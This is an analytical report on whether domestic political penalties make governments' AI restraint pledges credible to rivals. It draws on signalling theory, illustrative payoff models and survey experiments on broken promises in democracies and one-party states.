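# Audience costs of AI restraint pledges in democracies and in one-party states

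## What audience costs are and what counts as an AI restraint pledge

An audience cost is the political penalty a leader faces at home for breaking a public commitment, in addition to any penalty for the policy itself. The idea comes from the study of military crises, where it helps explain why one government believes another's threats. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because governments have begun promising to limit or regulate dangerous AI development in their own countries, and a rival deciding whether to do the same has to judge how far to trust those promises.

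In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required the developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the federal government. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), discussed the order in *Costly signaling* (2023), an op-ed for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and stressed the importance of clear signals in AI policy. An official in Beijing who read the order as a signal would have wanted to know what would happen to the US government if it changed its mind. If nobody in the United States would much care, Beijing learns from the order what Washington preferred in October 2023 but very little about what Washington will do later.

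### Why a rival discounts a promise that costs nothing

James Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) gives the standard account of the problem. In its model, state A can seize some share of a disputed good, and state B then either accepts the loss or goes to war. A does not know how willing B is to fight. Before A acts, B announces which interests it considers vital. A costless announcement does not change what A does. If A seized less after a tough statement, B would make one whether or not it was willing to fight, so A would learn nothing from it.

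Fearon's historical example is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true but had little effect, because German leaders knew that Russia had reason to sound tough whatever it intended. Three days before the warning, the German secretary of state had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

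Like a threat, a promise to hold back AI may be insincere. It is an assurance, a promise not to do something harmful, whereas a threat is a promise to do it. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, distinguishes the two by what the sender is tempted to exaggerate, which is its hostility when it makes a threat and its harmlessness when it offers an assurance. A government that means to slow its AI programme will say so, but so will one that means to press on, because it gains if its rival relaxes.

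Now suppose that breaking the promise would do the leader serious political damage at home. A sincere government expects to avoid that damage, while an insincere one expects to suffer it in full and may prefer to say nothing. This fits the general rule in Yoder's article that a credible signal has to be costly to a dishonest sender, though not necessarily to an honest one. Fearon lists domestic political costs among five common ways for leaders to make their announcements costly, along with mobilising troops and signing alliance treaties. He adds a condition that matters a good deal for one-party states, which is that the leader must be acting as somebody else's agent. A leader whose hold on office is perfectly secure has no audience to fear, and would have to stake the country's reputation abroad or spend real resources instead.

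Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modeled a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers a domestic audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on. Leaders who would not fight in the end therefore have reason to back down early, so staying in is evidence that a leader is willing to fight. Once the crisis has begun in this model, the relative size of the two sides' audience costs directly affects who backs down, while the military strength and interests that everyone could already observe do not.

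### Tied hands and sunk costs

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways to make a signal costly, only one of which binds the sender. A leader ties hands by arranging to incur a cost later, only if the commitment fails; audience costs are the main example. A leader sinks costs by incurring them immediately, whatever happens afterwards, as when a government pays to mobilise troops. Fearon had mainly threats in mind, but the political scientist Branislav Slantchev states the distinction so that it also covers promises. In his version, actors who tie their hands incur costs only if they fail to carry out "some threat or promise".

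Suppose a government gains K by keeping its pledge and B by breaking it. If it has already sunk a cost s, it compares K − s with B − s, so s does not affect its choice. If it would face an audience cost a for breaking the pledge, it compares K with B − a. A rival may learn something from the sunk cost about the kind of government it is dealing with, but only the audience cost changes the government's incentive to keep the pledge.

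In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. On average they do better by tying hands, even though the ability to do so raises the risk of war. Fearon also found it puzzling that the logic that rules out bluffing in the model seems plausible but does not operate in every real case.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that Fearon's two kinds of costly signal differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining these differences gives four mechanisms, adding installment costs and reducible costs to Fearon's two. Installment costs arise in the future whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. Reducible costs arise immediately, but the sender can offset them by doing what it said it would. For example, a state that builds bomb shelters loses less if it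 fights the war it threatened.

Quek then tested all four types of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each respondent read about a Country X that threatened war over a piece of territory, with one type of cost attached to the threat, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ran up to "extremely costly". Respondents then rated how likely X was to follow through. Sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made the threat more believable only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low. The respondents were members of the public judging an invented threat, so the finding may not carry over to officials judging a real promise. If it does, the domestic penalty for breaking a restraint pledge would have to be large to make the pledge more credible.

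### How the idea reached AI

In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for CSET. Their examples of tying hands were unilateral policy statements on AI, votes in multilateral bodies and public commitments to test models. Their sunk costs included licensing and registration requirements and large investments in testing facilities. Installment costs included continuing verification of AI systems and tools to account for the chips in data centres, and reducible costs included investment in more interpretable models. The report's three case studies cover military AI and autonomy, the American government's advocacy of "democratic AI", and the way companies release large language models. The second illustrates an unplanned cost, because by tying AI to democratic values Washington risked a breach with partners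 who do not share them and exposed itself to charges of hypocrisy.

The report defines costly signals more loosely than Fearon does, as statements or actions that will harm the sender if it backs down or fails to deliver. This fits tied hands but not sunk costs, which the sender bears whether or not it follows through. Licensing is also an awkward example of a sunk cost, since a government that repeals a licensing law stops bearing most of the burden. These problems may not matter much for the report's purpose, which was to give policymakers tools against misperception, but they do matter for judging whether a pledge binds. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that costly signals work differently now than in the Cold War, and that companies may weigh the costs differently from governments.

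In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply the same four mechanisms to the harder problem of how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Their "restraint" concerns the use of AI against other countries, whereas restraint pledges in this report concern its development at home. They argue that sunk costs would not show whether a country's intentions are benign. A country on its way to a decisive advantage wants to avoid a preventive attack whatever its intentions, and an aggressive country has more to gain from avoiding one, so it would accept any sunk cost that a benign country would. Tying hands is more promising in principle, but the penalty for breaking the commitment would have to exceed the gains from exploiting the advantage, which could be enormous. Patell and Guest also doubt that American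 voters would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit.

### What counts as a restraint pledge

A restraint pledge is a government's public commitment to limit, regulate or delay dangerous AI development in its own country. The definition excludes controls on what other countries can buy. It also excludes companies' promises, unless a government relies on them. A government breaches its pledge when it abandons it, weakens it or never carries it out. Failure to carry out a pledge is easy to overlook because a government that never drafts a bill gives critics no specific public event to respond to, unlike one that repeals a rule.

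Governments' pledges vary a good deal in firmness, depending on their form. One rough way to order them is by who could undo the pledge and how much they would have to do.

| Form | An AI example | What it takes to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | The King's Speech of July 2024, in which the British government said it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models | Inaction by the government |
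| Manifesto promise | The Labour Party's 2024 promise of binding regulation for the companies that develop those models | Inaction by the governing party |
| Voluntary accord | The accord that President Donald Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 | Any signatory's decision to ignore it |
| Executive order | Biden's order of October 2023, which Trump revoked in January 2025 | A president's signature |
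| Administrative rule | China's interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023 | A new rule from the issuing agencies |
| Party document | The Chinese Communist Party's decision of July 2024, with its call for a system of AI safety oversight | A change of line by the Party leadership |
| Statute | The European Union's AI Act of 2024 | A vote of the legislature |

The order of the table is only approximate. A party document in China has no legal force of its own, but the agencies that write the rules answer to the Party, so it sits below those rules in the table, closer to statute. The British entries are one promise in two forms, first as a party's offer to voters and then as part of a government's programme. A firm form does not guarantee a high audience cost, since voters may remember a slogan and never have heard of a regulation. But a firm and specific form makes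 a breach easier to recognise, because anyone can compare the text with the conduct.

### Three costs that look like audience costs

The first is the loss of support caused by the policy itself. Suppose a government lifts a limit on training large models and loses support. Some of the people it loses wanted the limit and would have been just as angry with a government that had never promised one. The audience cost is any further support the government loses because it had promised to keep the limit. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, gives the corresponding condition for threats, which is that the audience must think it worse to threaten and back down than never to have threatened. For a restraint pledge, the comparison is between two governments that develop the same dangerous system, only one of which had promised not to. This is hard to observe in practice because only one of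 the two cases actually happens.

Legal obstacles differ from audience costs, which can hold a government to a pledge that has no legal force. Repealing a statute takes a majority, parliamentary time and sometimes the consent of a second chamber, and these hurdles can hold a government to a pledge even if no voter cares about it. Patell and Guest similarly distinguish costly signals from "foreclosure guarantees", which would make the forbidden act difficult or impossible. Most laws fall between the two. They slow a determined government down, which may give an audience time to notice and object.

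Reputation cost is the loss of belief abroad in a state's future promises after it breaks one. Usage varies. The CSET report counts commitments before foreign as well as domestic audiences as tying hands, and Patell and Guest speak of international audience costs. It is useful to distinguish reputation cost from audience cost because different people impose them and a leader may face one without the other. The two can still be connected. According to Weeks, one reason people at home might punish a leader who bluffs is that the bluff has damaged the leader's standing abroad, and a new leader could restore the country's credibility.

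### The claim that democracies bind themselves better

Fearon concluded in 1994 that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly and clearly than authoritarian states. The usual reasoning is that a democratic leader cannot control the punishment for breaking a commitment, while a dictator who decides how long he stays in power cannot convincingly put his position at risk. If so, Beijing would have more reason to believe an American or British AI restraint pledge than Washington would have to believe a Chinese one.

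In 2008 Weeks wrote that scholars treated the democratic advantage as axiomatic, and several statistical studies appeared to support it. She disputed it, reporting that democracies have no significant signalling advantage over most autocracies. Others doubt that audience costs matter much in any kind of state. Quek cites Marc Trachtenberg's 2012 study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little evidence that the mechanism played a crucial part in any of them. Fearon's original theory did not limit audiences to voters. His list of those that have mattered historically, which Weeks quotes, includes kings, rival ministers and politburos.

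## When a domestic penalty makes a pledge believable

If rival ministers and politburos count as audiences, nearly every government has one. That is not enough to make its restraint pledge believable abroad. Six things have to be true:

1. The pledge is definite enough for people to recognise a breach.
2. The audience finds out about the breach.
3. The audience disapproves of it.
4. The audience can punish the leader.
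5. The penalty that the leader expects outweighs the temptation to break the pledge.
6. The rival knows all this.

If any of these premises is false, the argument fails. The threat of public anger cannot deter a breach that the public will never hear about, and even a severe penalty does not reassure a rival that does not know about it. A government may still keep its pledge because it fears the technology or because a law is hard to repeal, but then the domestic audience is not the reason to believe the pledge.

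A rival that was 90 per cent sure of each premise, and treated them as independent, would be only 53 per cent sure that all six were true. That figure is probably too low, because the premises tend to be true together. If a country's press can expose a breach, for instance, its voters can probably punish it. Still, a rival has to be very sure of each premise to be fairly sure of the conclusion.

Poor wording or secrecy can make a pledge ineffective whatever the public thinks of it. Patell and Guest give an example of poor wording from American proposals on war powers. A 2014 bill defined a "significant armed conflict" as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week or that the president expected to last that long. A first strike with AI-enabled weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in a day, so the definition might not cover it. A promise to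 regulate the most powerful AI models has a similar weakness if nobody has said which models those are.

Secrecy is a problem even where the law requires disclosure. An American president normally has to tell the congressional intelligence committees about a covert action before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances, he can limit this notice to eight members of Congress, and a further exception lets him report afterwards, "in a timely fashion". Patell and Guest think a president could use these exceptions to keep Congress uninformed indefinitely. An AI training run in a classified facility could be just as hard for an audience to notice, although training a model is not legally a covert action.

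### Binding a government and revealing its fear

A small model with arbitrary numbers illustrates how the size of the penalty matters. Let R be what a government gains from the rival's response to its pledge, such as a slowdown in the rival's AI programme. Let G be what the government gains by racing ahead, and A the penalty it expects for breaking the pledge.

A government that makes no pledge races ahead and gets G. One that keeps a pledge gets R. One that breaks a pledge gets R + G − A, because the rival has already responded by the time it learns of the breach.

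Once it has pledged, a government therefore keeps its word if A exceeds G. An ambitious government declines to pledge in the first place if both A and its own G exceed R. It would do better to pledge and cheat if A were smaller than R, or to pledge and keep its word if G were smaller than R.

Suppose the rival faces one of two governments and cannot tell which. A fearful government thinks racing ahead would be dangerous to itself, so its G is only 1. An ambitious government has a G of 10.

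| Reward and penalty | Fearful government (G = 1) | Ambitious government (G = 10) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 3, A = 2 | No pledge 1, keep 3, break 2 | No pledge 10, keep 3, break 11 | Both pledge, and the ambitious one breaks its word |
| R = 3, A = 5 | No pledge 1, keep 3, break −1 | No pledge 10, keep 3, break 8 | Only the fearful one pledges |
| R = 11, A = 12 | No pledge 1, keep 11, break 0 | No pledge 10, keep 11, break 9 | Both pledge and keep their word |

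Raising the penalty from 2 to 5 discourages an ambitious government from pledging, because it would now lose 5 by cheating and gain only 3 from the rival. The penalty is still too small to make such a government keep a pledge, since it would gain 10 by racing. The pledge has become a separating signal, an act that a sincere government will perform and an insincere one will not, so a rival that sees it can conclude that the government is fearful.

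With R = 11 and A = 12, the rival can count on the pledge whichever government it faces. But it cannot tell whether that government is afraid, because an ambitious government would make and keep the same pledge. To bind the ambitious government, the penalty must exceed what that government would gain by racing. To expose it, the penalty need only exceed what it would gain from the rival by lying, provided that gain is smaller than the gain from racing.

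Martin (2017) draws a similar distinction for international bodies in *International institutions*. These bodies can penalize members that break their commitments, but the penalties are limited, so the bodies are weak commitment devices. They can also impose burdens as a condition of membership, and other states can learn something about a state from its willingness to accept them.

If a rival only wants to know whether the government will observe a particular limit, it is enough that the pledge binds the government. Evidence of fear is more useful for predicting what the government will do where no pledge applies, for example in a new kind of AI research that nobody had thought to regulate. But the rival still has to interpret that fear correctly, because, as Yoder points out, a state trying to reassure another often leaves it unclear which issue explains its behaviour. A government might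 restrict AI because it fears losing control of the technology, or because it wants to protect jobs or to police speech. Only the first motive would give a rival much reason to expect caution in a secret military programme.

The model treats the reward, R, as fixed, but a real rival decides how much to offer in response to a pledge. A larger reward can make a false pledge worthwhile. If the penalty is 5 and the rival raises its reward from 3 to 6, the ambitious government gets 11 by making a false pledge and 10 by staying silent, so it pledges. Yoder suggests a remedy for a similar problem, in which a declining state faces a rising one. The declining state could maintain some limited containment however the rising state behaves, which would leave a hostile state with less to gain from pretending to be friendly.

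A sincere government may also decline to pledge. Yoder argues that reassurance is often costly even for honest states, because holding back can leave them vulnerable to third parties. Suppose a third country's AI programme raised the fearful government's gain from racing from 1 to 4. With R = 3 and A = 5, it would now do better to stay silent, as would the ambitious government, so the rival could not tell them apart.

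A pledge that combines a penalty for breaking it with an upfront expense can still be false. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) found that bluffing, which never happens in Fearon's models, becomes possible when a signal both sinks costs and ties hands. It studied military mobilisation, which costs money immediately and also improves a state's chances in a war. An AI licensing law may also do both, since a government spends money and political effort to pass it and might be penalised for repealing it later.

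### What the penalty consists of

The expected penalty A is the chance that a breach comes to light, times the chance that the audience then punishes the leader, times the size of the loss. If both chances are 0.5 and the loss is 20, A is 5. When R is 3, that is enough to stop the ambitious government from making a false pledge, which exposes it. Cutting either chance to 0.2, or the loss to 8, reduces A to 2, and the ambitious government goes back to making false pledges.

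The chance of exposure depends on the kind of breach. A secret training run is much harder to detect than the repeal of a rule. The public might therefore deter a government from repealing its pledge but not from secretly violating it.

The chance of punishment probably falls if the breach turns out well, which is part of Patell and Guest's doubt about American voters. The breaches that tempt a government most may therefore be the ones its public is readiest to forgive, in which case A falls as G rises. If success reduced the chance of punishment from one half to one tenth, A would fall from 5 to 1, and even the fearful government would lose nothing by breaking its word.

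One way to keep punishment likely is to make it automatic. Patell and Guest cite the "snapback" rule that the UN Security Council adopted with the Iran nuclear deal in 2015. Any party to the deal could report a serious failure to comply, and UN sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. That penalty came from abroad, and it is hard to think of a domestic audience that could bind itself in the same way, since voters who are furious about a breach may have other concerns by the next election.

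The loss is limited because a leader can lose office only once. Suppose the leader values office at 20. For A to reach the 12 that binds the ambitious government, the probabilities of exposure and punishment have to multiply to 0.6, as they do if exposure is 80 per cent likely and punishment 75 per cent likely. If the gain from racing were 30, though, the penalty would be too small even if exposure and punishment were both certain.

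A small penalty may also fail to make a pledge more believable to a rival, as it failed to with the respondents in Quek's experiment. Quek told them how large each penalty was, but a foreign government would have to estimate it, probably with a wide margin of error.

### When the gains outgrow the penalty

The temptation could be extreme in the case Patell and Guest study, an American promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They suppose that AI might give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could secure the outcomes it wanted indefinitely. They claim only that other governments might fear such an advantage enough to consider a preventive attack, not that AI could provide it.

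Such a promise has to remain credible after AI has made the country that gave it far more powerful. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. If AI brings enormous economic growth, for example, a fine that would be severe today may hardly matter later. Other countries may also lose their ability to retaliate. Voters, officials and soldiers could likewise lose their ability to punish their own government if AI made it less dependent on them. In the illustrative model, a penalty of 12 restrains the ambitious government when G is 10, but not if G rises to 30. A rival that expects such a rise has reason to doubt the pledge today.

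The problem also arises outside AI. According to Yoder, growing power makes a state's threats more credible, because the state will be more willing to fight later, but it makes its assurances less credible, because the state will have less need to cooperate. In the early 2000s China had done little to challenge the international order. American observers could not infer much about its intentions from this, because even a hostile China would have had good reason to cooperate while its economy grew.

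In Patell and Guest's formal model, state A is either restrained or aggressive, and makes a promise that carries a penalty if broken. State B then decides whether to start a preventive conflict, which would harm both. If B does not, A gains an advantage and decides whether to exploit it. If the penalty is at least as large as an aggressive state's gain from exploitation, there is an equilibrium in which both types of state make the promise and keep it. B is then safe but does not learn which type A is.

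In the model, B attacks any state that does not make the promise. An aggressive state would normally rather promise than fight, so the promise cannot reveal whether A is aggressive. The exception is an aggressive state that prefers conflict now both to incurring the penalty for exploitation and to leaving its advantage unused. Suppose A would lose 4 from conflict and gain 10 from exploitation. The promise would then separate the two types only if the penalty were at least 14 and the aggressive state expected to lose at least 4 by leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because B might catch up.

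A restraint pledge differs in several ways, some of them helpful. A rival is unlikely to attack a country just for failing to promise AI regulation, so an ambitious government can stay silent and keep racing. This makes a pledge a clearer sign that the government making it is afraid.

The temptation is also likely to be smaller, at least at first. Weakening a testing requirement may give a country's companies a few months' advantage, which is far short of world dominance. If more capable systems are also more dangerous to the country that builds them, G might not rise with power, and it could even fall for a government that took the danger seriously. The power shift problem is worst for a government that expects AI to bring great power and little danger.

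Patell and Guest's doubt about voters applies only partly to AI restraint pledges. A promise to spare adversaries mostly protects foreigners, but a promise to limit dangerous AI at home also protects the voters who would have to enforce it, so they have their own reasons to object to a breach. However, some of their anger would be about the danger itself, and in the model, that anger lowers G rather than raising A.

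Patell and Guest consider placing valuable assets in escrow for cases where no audience could impose a large enough penalty. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction and use them remotely, knowing that it might lose them if it broke its promise. This would not require voters to care about the breach. But the chips might be worth little next to the gains from AI, and a sufficiently powerful country might take them back. Patell and Guest regard the idea as speculative and say the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like it today.

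### When the government changes

Signalling models usually assume that a government's preferences stay the same after it sends the signal. But preferences can change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. New people may take office, or the same people may come to want different things, particularly as dominance comes within reach. Fearon described a version of this problem in 1997. In a passage that Yoder quotes, he argued that long-term commitments are tied less directly to the leader who makes them than crisis commitments are, "because leaders and circumstances change over time".

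Patell and Guest let p be the probability that a restrained government turns aggressive before it acquires its advantage. If the rival would lose c from preventive conflict and V from exploitation, it holds back only if p is at most c/V. For example, if it would lose 10 from conflict and 100 from exploitation, it can tolerate a 10 per cent chance that the government turns aggressive. A 3 per cent chance each year would add up to about 9 per cent after three years and 11 per cent after four, so the rival could accept a promise that had to last three years but not four.

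This calculation assumes that a government that turned aggressive would break the promise, but it would not if the penalty were already large enough to deter an aggressive government. In the illustrative model, suppose that a fearful government pledges and its G then rises from 1 to 10. It breaks the pledge if the penalty is 5 but keeps it if the penalty is 12. A pledge that worked only by revealing fear is therefore more fragile than one that would have bound either type of government. Even the latter can fail if a new government sees larger gains than the old one did, or faces a smaller penalty because someone else made the promise.

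Some of Patell and Guest's proposals address this problem. The United States could give important posts to people with a record of restraint and use regular diplomacy to renew its assurances, so that a rival had recent evidence. They do not expect either to be enough. An official who has always been cautious might become less so once the country was much stronger than its rivals.

### How sure a rival has to be

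Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases in which the rival is uncertain. The rival may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, or that the United States would want to use such an advantage. The promise then only has to reassure the rival enough to keep it from starting a war. The rival may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise need not last forever.

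Their inequality gives a sense of how much this could matter. Suppose again that the rival would tolerate a 10 per cent chance of exploitation. If it thinks there is an even chance that a decisive advantage is possible, and an even chance that the United States would gain one if so, it would expect a broken promise to harm it in only a quarter of cases. It could then hold back even if it thought the United States was 40 per cent likely to break its word.

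Uncertainty does less to help a pledge to limit AI development. The same inequality applies if V is what the rival loses by slowing down while the other side cheats, and c is what it loses if both sides keep racing. Doubts about whether AI will bring dominance reduce V and make the rival more willing to slow down, but doubts about whether AI is dangerous reduce c and make it less willing. If the rival halves both estimates, it needs the same confidence in the pledge as before.

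The two kinds of promise also require different things from a rival that remains unsure. Patell and Guest want the rival to refrain from a drastic step it would probably prefer to avoid anyway. A government that offers AI restraint in the hope of reciprocity wants its rival to give something up, and an unconvinced rival can carry on as before. But a rival can also respond partially. Yoder notes that partly credible reassurance is often possible while power is shifting, and that uncertainty about China's intentions led the United States to hedge without going to war. A rival that half believed an AI restraint pledge might slow its largest training runs while keeping the chips and staff needed to speed them up again.

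## Do citizens punish a broken promise of restraint?

Public disapproval of a breach is easier to test than most of the other premises, because researchers can describe a breach to people and ask what they think of it. Political scientists have done this many times for threats of war that a leader failed to carry out. They have paid much less attention to promises to hold back, which are more like a restraint pledge.

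### Why the record of broken promises misleads

Past cases of leaders who broke their word can mislead about how severely citizens punish it, because leaders choose whether to break a promise. A leader who expects a severe penalty will usually keep the promise or avoid making it, so most recorded breaches are ones that the leader expected to get away with. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) describes how this has hampered research on threats. If audience costs were large enough to observe, leaders would foresee them and never back down. Some researchers therefore call audience costs the "dark matter" of political science.

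In the illustrative model, an ambitious government breaks its pledge when the penalty is 2 and makes no pledge when the penalty is 5. A historian who collected broken pledges from many such countries would find only penalties of 2 and might wrongly conclude that the public never cares much.

Earlier studies often used a country's level of democracy as a stand-in for its audience costs. Using it here would mean assuming that democracies have higher audience costs, which is part of what needs testing.

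The record still has some value, because leaders misjudge the public and inherit promises they would never have made. But if one government drops an AI pledge and its citizens don't punish it, that is only weak evidence that another government would go unpunished too. The first may have dropped the pledge because it knew its own voters were indifferent.

### What experiments on threats found

In a survey experiment, the researcher randomly chooses which respondents read about a broken promise, so the leader's foresight no longer matters. Michael Tomz used this method in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007) to provide the first direct evidence of audience costs. Respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version the American president stayed out, and in another the president threatened to intervene and then did nothing. The United States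 stayed out in both versions, so Tomz could attribute the difference in approval to the empty threat.

Backing down raised disapproval of the president by 16 percentage points. Tomz also varied the invader's type of government, its motive, its power and the American interests at stake, and found audience costs across a wide range of conditions. They were larger when the president had escalated further before backing down, and they appeared throughout the population, especially among politically active citizens.

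Tomz thought that people punished the president because they cared about the country's international reputation, though he called the evidence for this preliminary. According to *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015), 72 per cent of respondents in Tomz's study said they disapproved because the president had said one thing and done another. Excluding those who thought the president incompetent for misreading the situation lowers the figure to 61 per cent.

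### Acting after a promise not to act

Levy and colleagues use "backing out" for breaking a threat by failing to act, and "backing in" for breaking a pledge of restraint by acting. Their main historical example is Abraham Lincoln, who declared in his first inaugural address in 1861 that there would be no invasion of the Southern states. After the Confederate bombardment of Fort Sumter in April, he still maintained that he did not intend to invade Virginia "as I understand the word invasion". By the end of June he had called two war councils to authorise an attack on Southern forces at Manassas Junction, in Virginia. A leader who promises to limit "dangerous" AI could similarly reinterpret the word "dangerous".

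If people value consistency for its own sake, they should punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then intervenes ("backing in") as well as one who threatens to intervene and then doesn't ("backing out"). Levy and colleagues tested this on 2,226 Americans between June and August 2014, using a version of Tomz's scenario. The president either threatened to send troops if the invasion continued or said that the United States would stay out. The invasion then continued, and the president either sent troops or did not. Some respondents whose president changed course also read that new information had prompted the change.

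| What the president said | What the president did | Reason given for a change of course | Respondents who approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | No change | 51% |
| Would send troops | Sent troops | No change | 53% |
| Would send troops | Stayed out | None | 29% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | None | 41% |
| Would send troops | Stayed out | New information | 65% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | New information | 51% |

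To measure the penalty for inconsistency, Levy and colleagues compared presidents who made the same final decision. The penalty for backing out of a threat was 22 points, the difference between 51 and 29 per cent. The penalty for backing in, or breaking a promise of restraint, was 12 points, the difference between 53 and 41 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4 to 19. People therefore punished a broken promise of restraint about half as severely as a broken threat.

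A leader who has already made the promise must choose between keeping it and breaking it. In this scenario, a president who had promised to stay out had 51 per cent approval after staying out and 41 per cent after going in, a loss of 10 points. A president who had threatened to intervene lost 24 points by staying out. The two policies were about equally popular when the president had been consistent. Racing and holding back on AI may not be equally popular, and a gap in their popularity could easily outweigh a 10-point loss.

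The respondents came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and 86 per cent of them were under 44, compared with 44 per cent of American adults. Levy and colleagues got similar results when they looked separately at groups such as men and women. They also asked respondents for their opinion of the president's first statement before revealing what happened next, which may have made the inconsistency more noticeable. When they dropped that question in a smaller follow-up survey, the overall results stayed much the same.

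### Why the penalty was smaller

One of the two explanations Levy and colleagues offer is that respondents may have made excuses for the president. When the researchers gave no reason for the change of course, respondents were 8 points more likely to assume that new information had prompted it if the president had gone in than if the president had backed out. People may naturally suppose that a government that suddenly changes its mind about a war has learned something alarming, and they might assume the same of one that abruptly resumed a suspended AI programme.

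The other explanation is that the promise was vaguer than the threat. The threat was to send in troops if the attack continued. The promise was only that the United States would stay out, which respondents may have taken to mean "at this time". Levy and colleagues suggest testing promises with firmer wording, up to "under no circumstances will we ever intervene". A promise to "seek to legislate" on powerful models is at the vague end of that range. A promise to allow no training run above a stated size before a stated date would be much harder to reinterpret.

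The follow-up questions also show that people can notice the damage from a broken promise without minding it much. When the president backed in, the share of respondents who doubted that other countries would believe future American promises rose by more than 30 points, about as much as when the president backed out. But the share who thought the president incompetent rose by only 8 points, compared with more than 30 for backing out, and there was little sign that people thought the country's reputation had suffered. Levy and colleagues suspect that many people take "reputation" in security matters to mean a reputation for resolve, which a president who sends troops has not lost. They advise caution about these results because respondents may have understood the questions differently.

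### Inconsistency and belligerence

People who disapprove when a president makes a threat and backs down may dislike the inconsistency or the belligerence of the original threat. Kertzer and Brutger separated these two reactions in *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016). The usual experiment combines them because it compares a president who threatened and backed down with one who never threatened. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, similarly argues that this comparison biases experiments in favour of finding audience costs. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) adds incompetence as another thing voters might be reacting to.

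The experiment by Levy and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the two parts. Suppose that making a threat costs a president b points whatever happens next, and that breaking a commitment costs i points whichever way the president breaks it. A president who backs out has done both and one who stays out has done neither, so they differ by i + b. A president who backs in has only broken a commitment and one who threatens and then goes in has only made a threat, so they differ by i − b. Setting i + b = 22 and i − b = 12 gives i = 17 and b = 5.

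On these assumptions, the 12-point figure understates how much people dislike a broken promise of restraint, because its comparison group contains a president who lost 5 points by making a threat. But the estimate depends on people minding both kinds of inconsistency equally. The data also fit Levy and colleagues' view that people mind backing in less, in which case b could be zero and the 12 points could be the whole inconsistency cost.

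Suppose a government breaks a promise to limit the training of large AI models in order to keep up with a rival. It faces the inconsistency cost, as it would after failing to carry out a threat. People who dislike belligerence object to a threat as soon as a leader makes it, but they have no reason to object to a promise of restraint. They may object later, when the government starts racing, but only the extra anger caused by the earlier promise is an audience cost. Voters who want the country to stay ahead may approve of the breach because it lets the government race, and they may outnumber those who object.

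The choice of comparison could therefore change the result a good deal. A government that broke a promise of restraint might look moderate next to one that had boasted it would win the AI race. The fairer comparison is with a government that raced after saying nothing. Levy and colleagues point out that silence is different from a promise to stay out, but none of their groups had a president who said nothing.

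The Duck of Minerva post also casts doubt on the idea that people punish broken threats to protect their own country's reputation. In an experiment it describes, American respondents disapproved of leaders who backed down, whatever the leader's nationality. A foreign leader's empty threat does not harm American credibility, so the respondents must have objected for some other reason. This may be good news for AI pledges, because if people punished leaders only for damaging the nation's standing, a leader could escape punishment by arguing that falling behind in AI would damage it more.

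### A replication that found no penalty

*Type II Audience Costs* (Quek, 2017), which used a design similar to that of Levy and colleagues, also found that members of the public punished a leader for backing in, meaning violating a commitment to peace. Han and Fu put the same question to Chinese respondents in *Reducing Audience Costs from Backing Down or Backing In*.

But Takei and Paolino reproduced only half of the original result when they repeated the experiment of Levy and colleagues in July and August 2021. They report in *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) that people again punished a president for backing out, but that a president who entered a war after promising to stay out had no less support than one who had been consistent.

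This failure is serious for AI pledges because it concerns the half of the experiment that resembles them. The true penalty could still be above zero. An experiment with groups as large as those of Levy and colleagues would detect a true penalty of 12 points about nine times in ten, but one of 4 points, the bottom of their confidence interval, only about one time in five. It is therefore easier to reconcile the two studies, one of which found a penalty and one of which did not, if the true penalty is small than if it is large and stable.

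Takei and Paolino also suggest that the penalty may depend on the period or the context. Their survey coincided with the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, which may have changed how people thought about presidents, promises and wars, though it is hard to say in which direction. If attitudes to backing in can change within seven years, a rival could not safely assume that a pledge made today would still carry a penalty by the time the government wanted to break it.

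### The excuse that a rival is racing

A government that drops an AI pledge will probably justify it by saying that a rival is racing ahead and that the national interest leaves it no choice. Both excuses have worked in experiments.

New information can reduce the punishment. Levy and colleagues told some respondents that the president had broken a promise to stay out of a war after learning that going in was in the country's interest, and that military experts agreed. Approval rose from 41 to 51 per cent, 2 points below that of a president who had threatened to go in and done so, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. Presidents who threatened to go in but backed out had 65 per cent approval when they cited new information, 14 points more than if they had never made a threat.

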